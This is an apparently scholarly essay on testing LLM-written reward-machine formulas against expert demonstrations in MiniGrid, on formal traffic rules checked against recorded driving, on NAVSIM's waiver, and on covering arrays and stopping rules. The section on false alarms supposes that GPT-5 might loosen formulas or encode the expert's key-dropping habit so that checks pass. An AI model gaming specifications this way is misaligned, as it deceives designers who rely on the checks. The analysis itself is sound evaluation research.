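For the expert in the example, r is zero, so there are no witnesses in ten runs or in 10,000. Varying the starting positions and covering all 36 missions makes no difference, since the expert always drops the key. A larger sample does give a tighter bound on r, and 10,000 runs with no witness show that r is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. That conclusion is correct for the expert, but the specification is about all the trajectories that the environment allows.

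Large public datasets can have this problem because they often come from a single program. The Farama Foundation's *optimal v0*, for example, contains 1,000 episodes of BabyAI's Open level, all from the platform's expert bot. *BabyAI* (2018) describes the bot as hand-built using its designers' knowledge of the tasks. It breaks each instruction into subgoals, such as opening a door or picking up or dropping an object, and searches for the shortest path between them. If such a program has a rule for what to do with a used key, it follows that rule in every episode.

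Demonstrations also differ between experts in ways the task does not require. On a level where the agent has to go to a red ball among grey boxes, a learner needed between 8,400 and 12,400 of the bot's demonstrations to imitate it successfully, but only 1,500 to 2,100 from an agent trained by reinforcement learning. *BabyAI* attributes this difference to the trained agent and the learner having the same neural network architecture.

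### A wrong formula with the same test result

GPT-5's short door formula, "door_state = open", produces the same result for a different reason. It becomes false whenever the agent stands in the doorway, and the agent has to pass through the doorway to reach the key and again on the way back. Every completed run therefore violates persistence at least twice, whichever policy controls the agent.

The correct ψ² and the faulty ψ¹ both fail on all ten expert runs, so a designer can't tell from the number of violations alone which formula needs repair. The correct formula has a witness outside the sample, whereas the short ψ¹ has none anywhere. A solver can settle both cases by searching for a witness, which is how Z3 exposed the short door formula.

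Without a solver, the designer can look for a witness by editing the recorded runs. Suppose the expert opens the locked door, turns right, drops the key, turns left and walks to the goal. If the rules are deterministic, the designer can replay the actions from the same start without "drop". The two turns cancel out, and the agent reaches the goal with the key in hand. Editing ten such runs from different starts gives ten witnesses.

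No such edit can produce a witness for the short door formula, because a run that never passes through the doorway never reaches the key. But failing to find a witness by editing is weaker evidence than the solver's "unsatisfiable" result, because the designer may have missed the right edit.

### How a false alarm changes the formulas

The pipeline of Potteiger and colleagues keeps prompting the language model until the formulas satisfy the specifications. If a designer replaces the solver with the key-dropping expert, the correct ψ² can never pass. GPT-5 could rightly return the formula unchanged, but it would fail the next round for the same reason, so the loop can end only with a different formula.

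The prompt contains little to help the model recognize the false alarm. It identifies the second subtask as the one that failed, but it includes no run in which the agent keeps the key, because the expert never produced one.

Potteiger and colleagues do not report what a model did in this situation, but bad formulas that would pass are easy to find. One is "the key is not lying in the room where it started". This is true while the agent carries the key and stays true after the expert drops it by the locked door, so with this formula all the expert's runs satisfy persistence. The formula also meets the other four specifications, and even a solver would accept it.

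If an agent drops the key in the corridor before unlocking the door, the formula stays true, so the agent receives no penalty and the tree moves on to the locked door. The masks for that subtask presumably leave out "pick up", as the masks for the first door do, so the agent can't recover the key or open the door. The original ψ² would have handled this case correctly.

The model could also write the expert's habit into the reward. Suppose it keeps this loosened ψ² and changes ψ³ to "the locked door is open or hidden, and the key is on the floor". In every expert run, ψ³ turns true when the key lands beside the door and stays true until the end, so the expert's runs all pass. But an agent that keeps the key never completes the third subtask, so it receives no reward for that subtask or the fourth. Run B would be a counterexample to completion correctness that a solver could find.

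### How the habit gets into the action masks

Potteiger and colleagues suggest drafting the action masks from the expert's runs, assuming that the expert completes the subtasks in sequence. The key-dropping expert does not meet that assumption, because it undoes the second subtask after finishing the third.

When the locked door opens, the first three completion formulas are true and the tick reaches the navigation leaf of the fourth subtask. The expert turns right and drops the key, and both actions go on the list for this leaf. Now ψ² is false, so the tick stops at the second subtask for the rest of the run. The expert's whole walk to the goal goes on the lists for *fetching the key*. If the expert always turns right before the drop, the lists look like this:

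| Leaf | Expert that keeps the key | Expert that drops the key |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask 2, going to the key | left, right, forward | left, right, forward |
| Subtask 2, next to the key | left, right, pick up | left, right, pick up, forward |
| Subtask 4, going to the goal | left, right, forward | right, drop |
| Subtask 4, next to the goal | left, right, forward | none, because the leaf never runs |

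With the lists on the right as masks, an agent that has just opened the locked door can only turn right or drop the key. It has to drop the key to reach the goal, so the masks force the learner to copy the expert's habit. The language model can refine the lists and might detect that an agent can't go to the goal without "forward", but it is less likely to detect an action missing from a list that otherwise looks sensible.

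The documentation can cause omissions too. For the MiniGrid tasks other than DroneSupplier, Potteiger and colleagues took the action space from the official web pages, and the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page lists "drop" as unused. A model given this page may therefore leave "drop" out of every mask.

Masks can restrict an agent too much even when they do not come from demonstrations. In the gripper task with two targets, agents without masks sometimes had a higher average success rate than agents with GPT-5's masks. Potteiger and colleagues think the masks may have kept the agent from learning a better solution. They consider the loss minimal, because the results of the four training runs overlapped.

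### What the expert's runs reveal about the reward

The key-dropping expert's failed check points to a weakness in the reward machine, even though this expert gives a misleading result for persistence. The rewards that the tree would give the two runs show this weakness. Suppose every leaf outputs +1 when its formula turns true and −1 when it turns false, the agent counts as near an object at a distance of one cell, and there are no masks. Both runs earn 6 up to the opening of the locked door, from three proximity formulas and three completion formulas, but their rewards differ after that.

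| Event | Run B, keeps the key | Run A, drops the key |
|---|---|---|
| Agent drops the key, ψ² turns false | does not occur | −1 |
| Agent walks away from the key, φ² turns false | does not occur | −1 |
| Agent comes within one cell of the goal | +1 | 0 |
| Agent reaches the goal | +1 | 0 |
| Total for the whole run | 8 | 4 |

The two zeros occur because the tick stops at the second subtask once the key is on the floor, so the fourth subtask's leaves output nothing when the agent reaches the goal. Potteiger and colleagues add a separate reward for completing the task, which both runs receive, but the run that drops the key earns only half as much from the tree as the other run.

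The penalty is the right signal if the agent drops the key on the way to the locked door. Once the door is unlocked, the agent no longer needs the key, so the tree sends it back unnecessarily.

This also matters for agents that never choose to drop the key, because in the random version of LockedRoom the key can fall by itself. If the probability of 0.05 applies at every step, an agent that walks ten steps from the locked door to the goal loses the key in about 40% of episodes. It then receives a penalty, and if the masks for the key follow the same pattern as those for the door, it has to pick the key up again before continuing. The effect is probably small, since agents with masks still completed the task in most episodes.

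A better completion formula for the second subtask would be

ψ²: key_position = −1 ∨ locked_door_state ≠ locked

In run A, this formula becomes true when the agent picks up the key and stays true until the end, so the run earns 8, the same as run B. It still becomes false if the agent drops the key too early.

The second half has to be "≠ locked", because "= open" would introduce a new fault. An agent could unlock the door, leave the key several cells away, come back, close the door and open it again. With "= open", ψ² would turn true when the agent reopened the door far from the key, which violates object-proximity correctness. "≠ locked" avoids this because an unlocked door in MiniGrid can close but never becomes locked again.

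If GPT-5 had responded to the false alarm with this formula, the machine would have improved. But the original ψ² satisfies persistence and fails a different requirement, that no run the designer considers acceptable should lose reward. This requirement is universal and is not among the five specifications.

### Possible, permitted and optimal behavior

Whether the key-dropping runs count against ψ² depends on what the designer takes a demonstration to be evidence of.

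At minimum, a demonstration proves that a sequence of states is possible in the environment. Even a random run proves this, so we don't have to trust the expert. That is enough to test an existential specification. If we read them only this way, the expert's runs show that an agent can drop the key and still finish, but not whether it can finish without dropping it.

A designer who trusts the expert can also conclude that what it does is *permitted*, so the machine should not penalize it. The key-dropping runs are then valid counterexamples to the original ψ². The recording alone can't establish that the behavior is permitted, because someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. The recording may also leave unclear which parts of a run result from a rule. In the run from *V-ICAL Bench*, the model turned aside before dropping the key because the task's rules forbade dropping keys on doors.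 Someone who saw only the recorded states might mistake the turn for a habit.

The strongest reading is that the expert's behavior is *optimal*, so no other behavior should earn more. Only this reading could justify a reward that requires the key to be on the floor, and it is false in LockedRoom. Turning aside, dropping the key and turning back takes three actions that the other run doesn't need. MiniGrid's usual reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), so with a limit of 190 steps, these three actions reduce the reward by about 0.014.

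Even if a dataset is called "optimal", a specification that its trajectories violate may still be valid. The original BabyAI bot knows only the parts of the grid it has seen, so it has to explore and may take a longer route than necessary. Choukrani, Malek and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-BabyBench*, let the bot see the entire grid so that it could always choose the best path. When they evaluated plans written by language models, they counted any plan that reached the subgoal as a success, even if it differed from the bot's, and used a separate score to compare its length with the bot's.

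### Finding out what is at fault

Persistence can fail even when the formula describes the object correctly and the expert has no alternative. The Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page describes a task where the agent must pick up a ball behind a locked door. A MiniGrid agent can carry only one object, so it has to put down the key before it can take the ball. If the completion formula for the key is "the agent holds the key", no completed run can satisfy persistence, and a solver would report the specification as unsatisfiable.

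Here the specification does not suit the task. Potteiger and colleagues define persistence assuming that completion formulas can remain true, but in this task one of them can't. The designer can exempt the key from persistence or use the formula with "≠ locked". The documentation lists "drop" as unused for this task too, and masks based on it would make the task impossible.

The Farama Foundation's *BabyAI KeyCorridorS3R3* page offers two datasets of the BabyAI expert bot performing this task. The bot must put down the key in every successful run, so a designer who tested "the agent holds the key" on these runs would see the same pattern of failures as in LockedRoom.

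When every expert run fails a check, the designer can work through the following questions. The third comes before the search for a witness because a solver returns "unsatisfiable" for both the short door formula and Key Corridor.

1. **Did the expert complete the task?** A run that does not end with g true can't be a witness for persistence. The expert may simply be unable to do the task. The Farama Foundation's *Key In Box* page, for example, notes that the BabyAI bot can't solve a level in which the key is inside a box. The layout can also be impossible. Choukrani and colleagues found one in which the agent had to open a green door and the only green key was in a room behind a locked green door.

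2. **Is the specification universal or existential?** If it is universal and the run follows the environment's rules, the violation is real, and the designer has to change the formula or the specification. A different expert would not help. If the specification is existential, the failure may be a false alarm, and the remaining questions apply to persistence.

3. **Was the subtask really undone when its formula turned false?** The designer can replay that step and look at the object. When the agent walks into the doorway, the door is as open as before, so the formula is wrong and the language model should repair it. When the expert drops the key, the key really is on the floor, and the formula is accurate.

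4. **Can the agent complete the task without undoing the subtask?** A solver or an edited run may supply the witnesses. If there are enough of them, the specification holds, and the designer should add runs from other experts instead of asking the model for a repair. If the rules of the task exclude a witness, as in Key Corridor, the designer should change the specification or loosen the formula. If the search merely ended without one, the question is still open.

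5. **Is the expert's behavior acceptable?** If it is, the formula may need loosening even though it satisfies persistence, and the new version has to go through all the checks again. If it isn't, the formula can stay as it is, and the designer should not draft action masks from that expert's runs.

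## Formal traffic rules tested on recorded human driving

Competent experts break valid rules in practice, and researchers have measured how often human drivers do. They wrote traffic laws as logical formulas and checked them against recordings of ordinary traffic, much as a designer checks a reward machine's formulas against expert runs.

### German motorways

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) took their rules from the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. They first stated each rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, and then translated it into metric temporal logic, which has operators for time. G(φ) means φ holds at every step from now on, and O with the interval [0, 3 s] means φ was true at some point in the last three seconds.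 In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) formalized rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic, which is simpler and cannot express such durations.

In simplified form, the rule about safe distance is

G((same lane ∧ other car in front ∧ ¬recent cut-in) ⇒ gap > d)

A driver has three seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in. The safe distance d depends on the driver's speed v and the speed w of the car in front:

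d = v²/(2 · 10) − w²/(2 · 10.5) + 0.3v

The first two terms are the braking distances of the two cars, which can decelerate at 10 and 10.5 m/s². The last term is the distance the driver covers during a 0.3-second reaction time. If both cars travel at 108 km/h, d is about 11 meters. If a driver at 126 km/h comes up behind a car at 90 km/h, d is 42 meters.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasts several seconds.

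| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake abruptly without a reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic in the lanes to the left | 99.17% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not turn around or reverse | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.56% |

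If a tester picked ten of these vehicles at random, the chance that all ten obeyed every rule would be about 1 in 23,000.

The violations were spread over many vehicles rather than concentrated among a few reckless drivers. 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one rule, and the violation rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3%, so fewer than 2% of vehicles can have broken more than one. The 100% compliance rate for the emergency lane rule is vacuous because the rule applies only in congested or slow traffic, which the recordings did not contain.

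### Drivers, measurements and formulas

A recorded violation can be the driver's fault, a measurement error or a flaw in the formula. Maierhofer and colleagues do not say how many of the motorway violations had each cause, but their formulas could produce false alarms. The speed rule has no tolerance, so a measured speed slightly above the limit at a single step counts as a violation. The exception for cut-ins works only if the recording includes the cut-in. If a car cut in just before coming into the drone's view, the driver behind it appears to be tailgating.

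The reaction time of 0.3 seconds, by contrast, makes the rule more lenient. It might suit an automated vehicle but is very short for a person. With a reaction time of one second, the safe distance at 108 km/h would rise from 11 to 32 meters, and even more drivers would fail. Many of the 37% who broke the distance rule were therefore probably too close by any reasonable standard. The violation rate still depends on the data and the parameters. *Encoding and monitoring responsibility sensitive safety rules* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) checked a related set of safety rules on selected traffic scenarios and found that violations were infrequent.

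Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used drone recordings of two German intersections regulated by signs. Almost all vehicles gave way when they had to, and about 90% satisfied the formula for stop signs. But most vehicles never passed a stop sign and so satisfied that formula vacuously. If fewer than half passed one, the roughly 10% that violated the formula were more than 20% of the vehicles it applied to.

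Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff give two reasons: some drivers rolled slowly past the line without stopping, and others stopped on the line or just after it. Both are things the drivers did, although a court might treat the second less seriously.

Some violations could also result from the formula itself. It requires the car to stand still for three seconds, less than one meter from the line. A driver who makes a full stop for two seconds fails, as does one who waits for a minute at 1.5 meters from the line and then drives on. The researchers chose both values and do not report how many vehicles failed only because of them.

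### How NAVSIM treats the human driver's violations

The same conflict arises when driving benchmarks score automated planners with rules that the recorded human also broke. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of this kind. A planner receives camera images and other data from a real drive and proposes a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulator then runs the trajectory and scores it on collisions, progress, comfort and similar criteria.

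In this first version, the human driver's trajectory scored 94.8 out of 100 on the test scenes. The benchmark's designers had already tried to remove scenes in which the human scored below 80, so the figure leaves out much of the driving that conflicted with the rules.

The second version added checks for lane keeping and traffic lights, together with a waiver. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, ignore a planner's violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. For each check m, which gives a score between 0 and 1, the exact rule is

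score = 1 if m(human) = 0, and m(planner) otherwise

A zero for collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving direction or traffic lights makes the total score zero, because these scores multiply the total. Lane keeping has a weight of 2 out of 16 in an average, so failing it lowers the total by at most 12.5%.

Cao and colleagues wanted to avoid penalizing planners for labeling errors and for sensible maneuvers, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. Their supplementary material gives an example of each problem. In one scene, a truck hid a traffic light that the dataset recorded as red, but other video frames showed that the light was green. In another, the human safely took a narrow turn past a parked car, but the predicted time to collision fell below the fixed threshold. Without the waiver, a planner that drove just like the human would have lost points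 in both scenes.

Cao and colleagues also warn that the waiver could hide important failures, because human driving is not always a reliable standard for safety. The waiver is still in use, and *CodeWAM* (2026), which presents a driving model, applies a corrected version. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after the correction under different names because they are not directly comparable.

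### How often the waiver applies

In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted, for each check, the scenes in which the human driver scored zero. The driver scored zero on at least one check in 12,576 of the 103,288 training scenes (12.2%).

| Check | What gives a score of zero | Scenes with a human score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | more than 0.5 m from the center line for 2 seconds, outside intersections | 9,982 |
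| Traffic lights | entering an area marked as closed by a red light | 2,156 |
| Driving direction | at least 6 m in an oncoming lane within one second, intersections included | 876 |
| Time to collision | predicted contact too soon | 18 |
| Collisions | a collision that is the driver's fault | 10 |
| Drivable area | leaving the drivable area | 0 |

In the test set, the human scored zero on at least one of these checks in 1,816 of 12,146 scenes, or 15%.

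The lane-keeping cases probably have several causes. In 32% of the scenes that Guo and colleagues analyzed, the human stayed within one meter of the center line, which may only show that a limit of half a meter is strict. In 9%, the human was more than 3.5 meters away. A lane change, an obstacle, a map error or bad driving could explain such a distance, and the waiver does not distinguish between them.

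Because the waiver depends only on whether the human scored zero, it does not compare the human's violation with the planner's. If the human drives 0.6 meters off center for long enough, a planner can drive six meters off center in that scene without failing the check. The waiver can also be too narrow. A human who drives between two and six meters in an oncoming lane scores 0.5, so the waiver does not apply, and a planner that copied the human exactly could lose half its score. The counts of Guo and colleagues, which include driving at intersections, imply 1,127 training scenes of this kind.

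### Effects on training and on rankings

Some developers also use the benchmark's scores to train planners. One planner, GTRS-Dense, chooses from 16,384 candidate trajectories and learns from labels that record which candidates pass each check. When the human driver scores zero on a check, the labeling program marks every candidate as passing it. Before this change, a median of 14,391 candidates (88%) had failed the lane-keeping check.

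Most of these candidates were not following the human's path. Guo and colleagues repeated the lane-keeping check with the human's path in place of the center line, and 64% of the excused candidates still failed. However, 82% also failed some other check, such as staying in the drivable area, so the waiver rarely made a bad candidate look good overall.

The waiver affected what the planner learned. Guo and colleagues measured how often the planner ranked a candidate that kept its lane above one that did not. The median was 71% in test scenes with a lane-keeping waiver and 98% in comparable scenes without one; guessing would give 50%. They then continued training with the original labels. The planner's lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points in test scenes where the human had scored zero on some check, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 elsewhere. Its successive plans became less consistent,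 and its total score without the waiver did not clearly change.

A software fault led to a much larger effect. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other traffic. It scored 79.6, while the human's recorded trajectory scored 74.0. With certain versions of the software libraries, a numerical error sent simulated cars kilometers off the road, including the one following the human's trajectory. The human therefore appeared to break the rules in almost every scene, so the waiver excused every planner.

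When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the human scored 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3. In a separate test on 450 scenes, they kept the waiver and replaced only the faulty solver, and the blind planners again came last. The numerical error was therefore the direct cause, but bad driving received credit for it because of the waiver. Guo and colleagues found no deviations of this size in their human trajectories, so this fault does not explain their 12.2%.

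### Why persistence needs no waiver

A traffic rule applies to every driver, so a single driver who runs a red light violates it, however many others obey. When a recorded driver appears to break a rule, the benchmark's designers can correct the label, change the formula, accept that the driver was wrong, or make an exception. The waiver makes the exception automatically, assuming that whatever the human did was permitted. This removes false alarms like the mislabeled green light, but it also excuses drivers who really ran a red light.

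A driver can break a traffic rule, so a violation in recorded driving doesn't necessarily mean that the law or its formula is wrong. This differs from an expert run that violates a universal specification for reward machines, where the problem is in the formula because those specifications constrain the formulas rather than the expert.

Persistence requires only that at least one run satisfy it, so the designer can resolve the false alarm about the dropped key by adding runs from another expert, without having to excuse any demonstrator's behavior.

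Copying NAVSIM's waiver would make the test worse. If a designer skipped the persistence check for every starting layout in which the expert's run fails it, the correct formula for the key would pass, but so would GPT-5's short door formula, because every expert run fails the check with that formula too. The error under test would trigger the exception, as happened with the faulty simulator.

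## What a set of expert policies should cover

An expert that keeps the key can supply witnesses for persistence, which an expert that drops the key never does. Potteiger and colleagues therefore recommend using several expert policies, but they do not explain how to choose them or combine their results. The rule for combining results matters most, because with the wrong rule each added expert makes the test worse.

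### Pooling the runs

The designer can put the runs of all policies, expert and random, into a single pool and apply two rules:

- A universal specification has to hold on every run in the pool.
- An existential specification holds if the pool contains N witnesses, whichever policies produced them.

Under these rules, adding experts cannot make the results less accurate. An extra run can turn a pass on a universal specification into a failure, or supply a missing witness for an existential one. Both changes are correct, because a counterexample or a witness is conclusive no matter which policy produced it.

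This is no longer true if the designer requires persistence on every run. Suppose each expert has a 20% chance of having a habit that undoes a finished subtask in all its runs, and each expert records at least ten runs. Correct formulas then pass the persistence check with these probabilities:

| Experts | If every run must be a witness | If ten witnesses in the pool are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
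| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 5 | 33% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 11% | over 99.99% |

A majority vote among the experts is no better, since three experts that drop the key would outvote two that keep it. For universal specifications, a majority vote misses faults instead. Suppose φ¹ is wrong only when the agent approaches the door from the side, and one expert in five does so. A designer who follows the majority would accept φ¹ even though a recorded run has already refuted it.

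*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni et al., 2025) applies the existential rule to a related problem. It looks for difficult starting states on which to test trained agents, but a state from which no agent could succeed would be useless, so the method runs several trained policies from each state and keeps the state only if at least one succeeds. The difficulty score is the share of policies that fail, except that it is 0 when they all fail. With five policies, a state scores 0.8 if four fail and 0 if all five do. Some states where every policy fails may be solvable, but discarding one loses only a test case, whereas rejecting a formula for lack of a witness can mean discarding a correct formula.

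The N witnesses should also come from different starting layouts. Ten experts that keep the key can produce ten different trajectories from the same layout. Counting these as one witness, as Potteiger and colleagues do with the solver's solutions, keeps a single easy layout from being enough to establish persistence.

### What to count

A designer also needs to know whether a new expert adds anything to the pool. Counting the different ways the expert makes the reward machine change state is more informative than counting the task variants it covers, because an expert with one fixed habit can cover all 36 variants.

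*Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) converts a specification into an automaton and counts how many of its states and transitions a set of tests visits. In its example, two short tests visit 60% of the states but only 36% of the transitions, so tests can visit most of the states and still leave most of the logic untested.

In LockedRoom, we can treat the first unfinished subtask as the state of the whole tree, because the tick stops there. This gives five states, including "all finished", and six ways to return from a later subtask to an earlier one. The designer can also count the sets of completion formulas that are true at the same step. Four formulas give 16 sets, all of which can occur. Another option is to count the completion formulas that turn from true to false. Only three can do so, because the episode ends when the agent reaches the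 goal.

The table gives these counts for four experts, using the LockedRoom formulas from earlier, with ψ² true only while the agent holds the key.

| Expert | States (of 5) | Returns to an earlier subtask (of 6) | Sets of true formulas (of 16) | Formulas that turn false (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoes nothing | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Puts the key down on the way and picks it up again | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
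| Drops the key after unlocking the door | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Closes the key room's door on leaving | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| All four together | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

The first expert reaches every state without undoing anything, so its runs cannot show whether a formula turns false when it should.

The second expert adds no new set of true formulas. While the key is on the floor, the same completion formulas are true whether the agent has not yet picked it up or has just put it down, so sets of formulas do not record the order of events.

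A count of returns to an earlier subtask misses anything that happens while the tree is already waiting for such a subtask. If an expert closes the key room's door and later drops the key, the tick is already stopping at the first subtask when the key is dropped. The drop therefore does not count as a return, although it does show up in the sets of true formulas.

The formula ψ³ never turns false for any expert in this group, so counting the formulas that turn false reveals a gap. To fill it, the designer needs an expert that closes the locked door again after opening it. But this count does not distinguish an agent that drops the key on the way to the locked door, while it still needs the key, from one that drops it afterwards.

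All these counts are also less reliable if the designer computes them with the formulas under test. With GPT-5's short door formula, the expert that undoes nothing appears to return to the first subtask each time it walks through the doorway, so the formula's fault raises the measured coverage. The designer can avoid this by counting facts in the saved states, such as "the door is closed" or "the key is on the floor".

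Some differences between experts, such as which room the agent enters first, do not affect the completion formulas. To include these, the designer has to list the strategic choices by hand, and the set may miss any choice left off the list. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides possible behaviors into a grid and counts the filled cells, but notes that the right grid depends on the domain, so it also measures how much the final states differ. In LockedRoom, the final state shows whether the agent dropped the key or closed a door, but not whether it put the key down on the way and picked it up again.

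### Combining the choices

Suppose the designer settles on four choices with two options each:

| Choice | Option 0 | Option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Key after unlocking | keep it | drop it |
| 2. Door of the key room | leave it open | close it |
| 3. First room entered | the right one | a wrong one |
| 4. Key on the way to the locked door | carry it straight there | put it down, then pick it up again |

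Four binary digits describe each policy. For example, 1000 is an expert that drops the key after unlocking the door and otherwise takes the first option. There are 16 such policies, which is still manageable, but the number doubles with each further choice.

Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings, and they often use a covering array. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) defines a covering array of strength t as a set of tests in which every combination of values for any t settings occurs at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists ACTS and PICT among the tools that can generate these arrays.

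For the four choices, five policies are enough to cover every pair:

1000, 1111, 0011, 0101, 0110

Across the five policies, choices 1 and 2, for example, take the values 10, 11, 00, 01 and 01, so all four combinations occur, as they do for the other five pairs. The number of policies needed grows slowly with the number of choices, and six are enough to cover every pair among ten yes/no choices.

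Yet none of these five experts provides a witness for persistence. A witness has to keep the key after unlocking the door, leave the key room's door open and not put the key down on the way, so choices 1, 2 and 4 must all be 0. Choice 3 does not matter, because entering a wrong room undoes nothing. Each of the five policies sets at least one of those three choices to 1, so the correct formulas would fail on every run.

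The designer can cover every triple with the eight policies that contain an even number of 1s:

0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100, 1111

For any three digits, exactly one value of the fourth makes the number of 1s even, so every combination of three options occurs in exactly one of these eight policies. The combination that persistence needs occurs in 0000. Running the eight policies once in each of the 36 task variants takes 288 runs, compared with 576 for all 16 policies, and provides 36 witnesses, one per variant.

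But a designer who knows what a witness requires does not need eight policies to find one. If we swap 0 and 1 for the first choice, the set of five becomes

0000, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110

This set still covers every pair, and it contains 0000. So whether a covering array includes a witness can depend on the arbitrary choice of which option to label 0. It is safer to start with the policy that undoes nothing and then choose the others to complete the coverage.

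This matters more as the list of choices grows. Suppose the designer adds a fifth choice, closing the locked door again. A witness then needs four choices to be 0, so covering every triple no longer guarantees one. The all-zero policy, here 00000, is a witness no matter how many ways there are to undo a subtask.

The formulas also affect how many choices matter. The looser ψ² from earlier stays true once the door is unlocked, even if the expert then drops the key. A witness then needs only choices 2 and 4 to be 0, so any set that covers all pairs includes a witness. In the original set of five, the witness is 1000, the expert that drops the key.

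### How many choices a fault involves

Covering arrays are better suited to universal specifications, where the designer is looking for a counterexample and does not know which choices will produce it. Covering every pair of options is enough if each fault appears whenever a particular two options occur together. Most of the evidence on whether faults are usually this simple comes from ordinary software.

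In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger a failure. For example, a microwave failure that occurs only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes requires two conditions. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of the failures required only one or two conditions, and none required more than six.

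They also cite a study of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. That software is closer to a reward machine because it had to work out sequences of operations. Tests of all pairs found over 80% of the correctness and convergence flaws, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarizes this research as the "interaction rule" that one or two factors cause most failures, and that progressively fewer involve three or more. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) reports that testing pairs of factors finds 70% of faults and testing triples finds 90%, but *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* puts the share for pairs at about half.

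The least favorable results come from train-control software. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that tests of all pairs found on average 52% of deliberately inserted faults, compared with 57% for triples and 60% for combinations of four. Inserted faults may differ from the ones programmers make, but the small gains suggest that the tests needed something besides larger combinations. The study proposes timing information as one possibility.

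Kuhn and colleagues warned that their approach may work less well for software whose behavior depends on sequences of events. This is a serious limitation here, because a reward machine is meant to track such sequences. For example, the earlier faulty ψ² with "= open" fails only if the agent leaves the key several cells from the locked door, then closes and reopens that door.

A covering array that includes "drops the key" and "closes and reopens the locked door" as choices will contain a policy that does both. But the fault does not appear if the policy reopens the door before it drops the key, or drops the key right beside the door. The designer can add the order of the two actions and the key's distance from the door as separate choices, but only if they suspect that these matter.

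When a covering array exposes a fault in ordinary software, the failed test may not show which combination of settings caused the failure. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* describes larger arrays that can identify the combination. A designer with recorded runs needs these arrays less, because the run shows the exact step at which a formula broke the specification.

### When to stop recording

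Stochastic policies may do something new on any run, so the designer has to decide when to stop recording. The designer can sort the runs into behavior classes, for example by the four choices, and estimate how likely another run is to fall into a class not yet in the pool.

The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is f₁/n, where n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of classes that occur exactly once. If 40 runs contain six such classes, the estimate is 6/40, or 15%.

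To see why this works, take one run out of the 40 and ask whether its class occurs among the other 39. It does not if the class occurs only once, which is the case for six of the 40 runs. In general, let pᵢ be the probability of class i. The expected number of classes that occur exactly once is

E[f₁] = Σ n · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that a run falls into a class not seen in n − 1 earlier runs. The designer can use the formula without knowing how many classes exist or how common they are.

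Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of random inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image library, 447 execution paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, it had fallen to about eight in ten million.

With 40 runs, the estimate is much less precise. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n, so with 40 runs the typical error could be up to 16 percentage points, about as large as the estimate. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that a stopping rule based only on this estimate can stop too early on small samples.

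The risk increases if the designer recalculates after every run and stops as soon as the number looks low, because some low values occur by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that remains valid however often the designer checks it. The method treats testing as a series of bets. Suppose the designer wants to show that fewer than 10% of runs would bring a new class. In a simple version, the designer starts with a capital of 1, which grows by 10% after each run with nothing new and falls to a tenth of its value after each run with a new class.

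If the true probability is 10%, the average factor per run is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the capital does not grow on average, and if the probability is higher, it shrinks. The capital therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 while the probability is still 10% or more. Once it reaches 20, the designer can stop with 95% confidence that the probability is below 10%. This takes 32 runs if none brings a new class, and each new class adds about 24 more.

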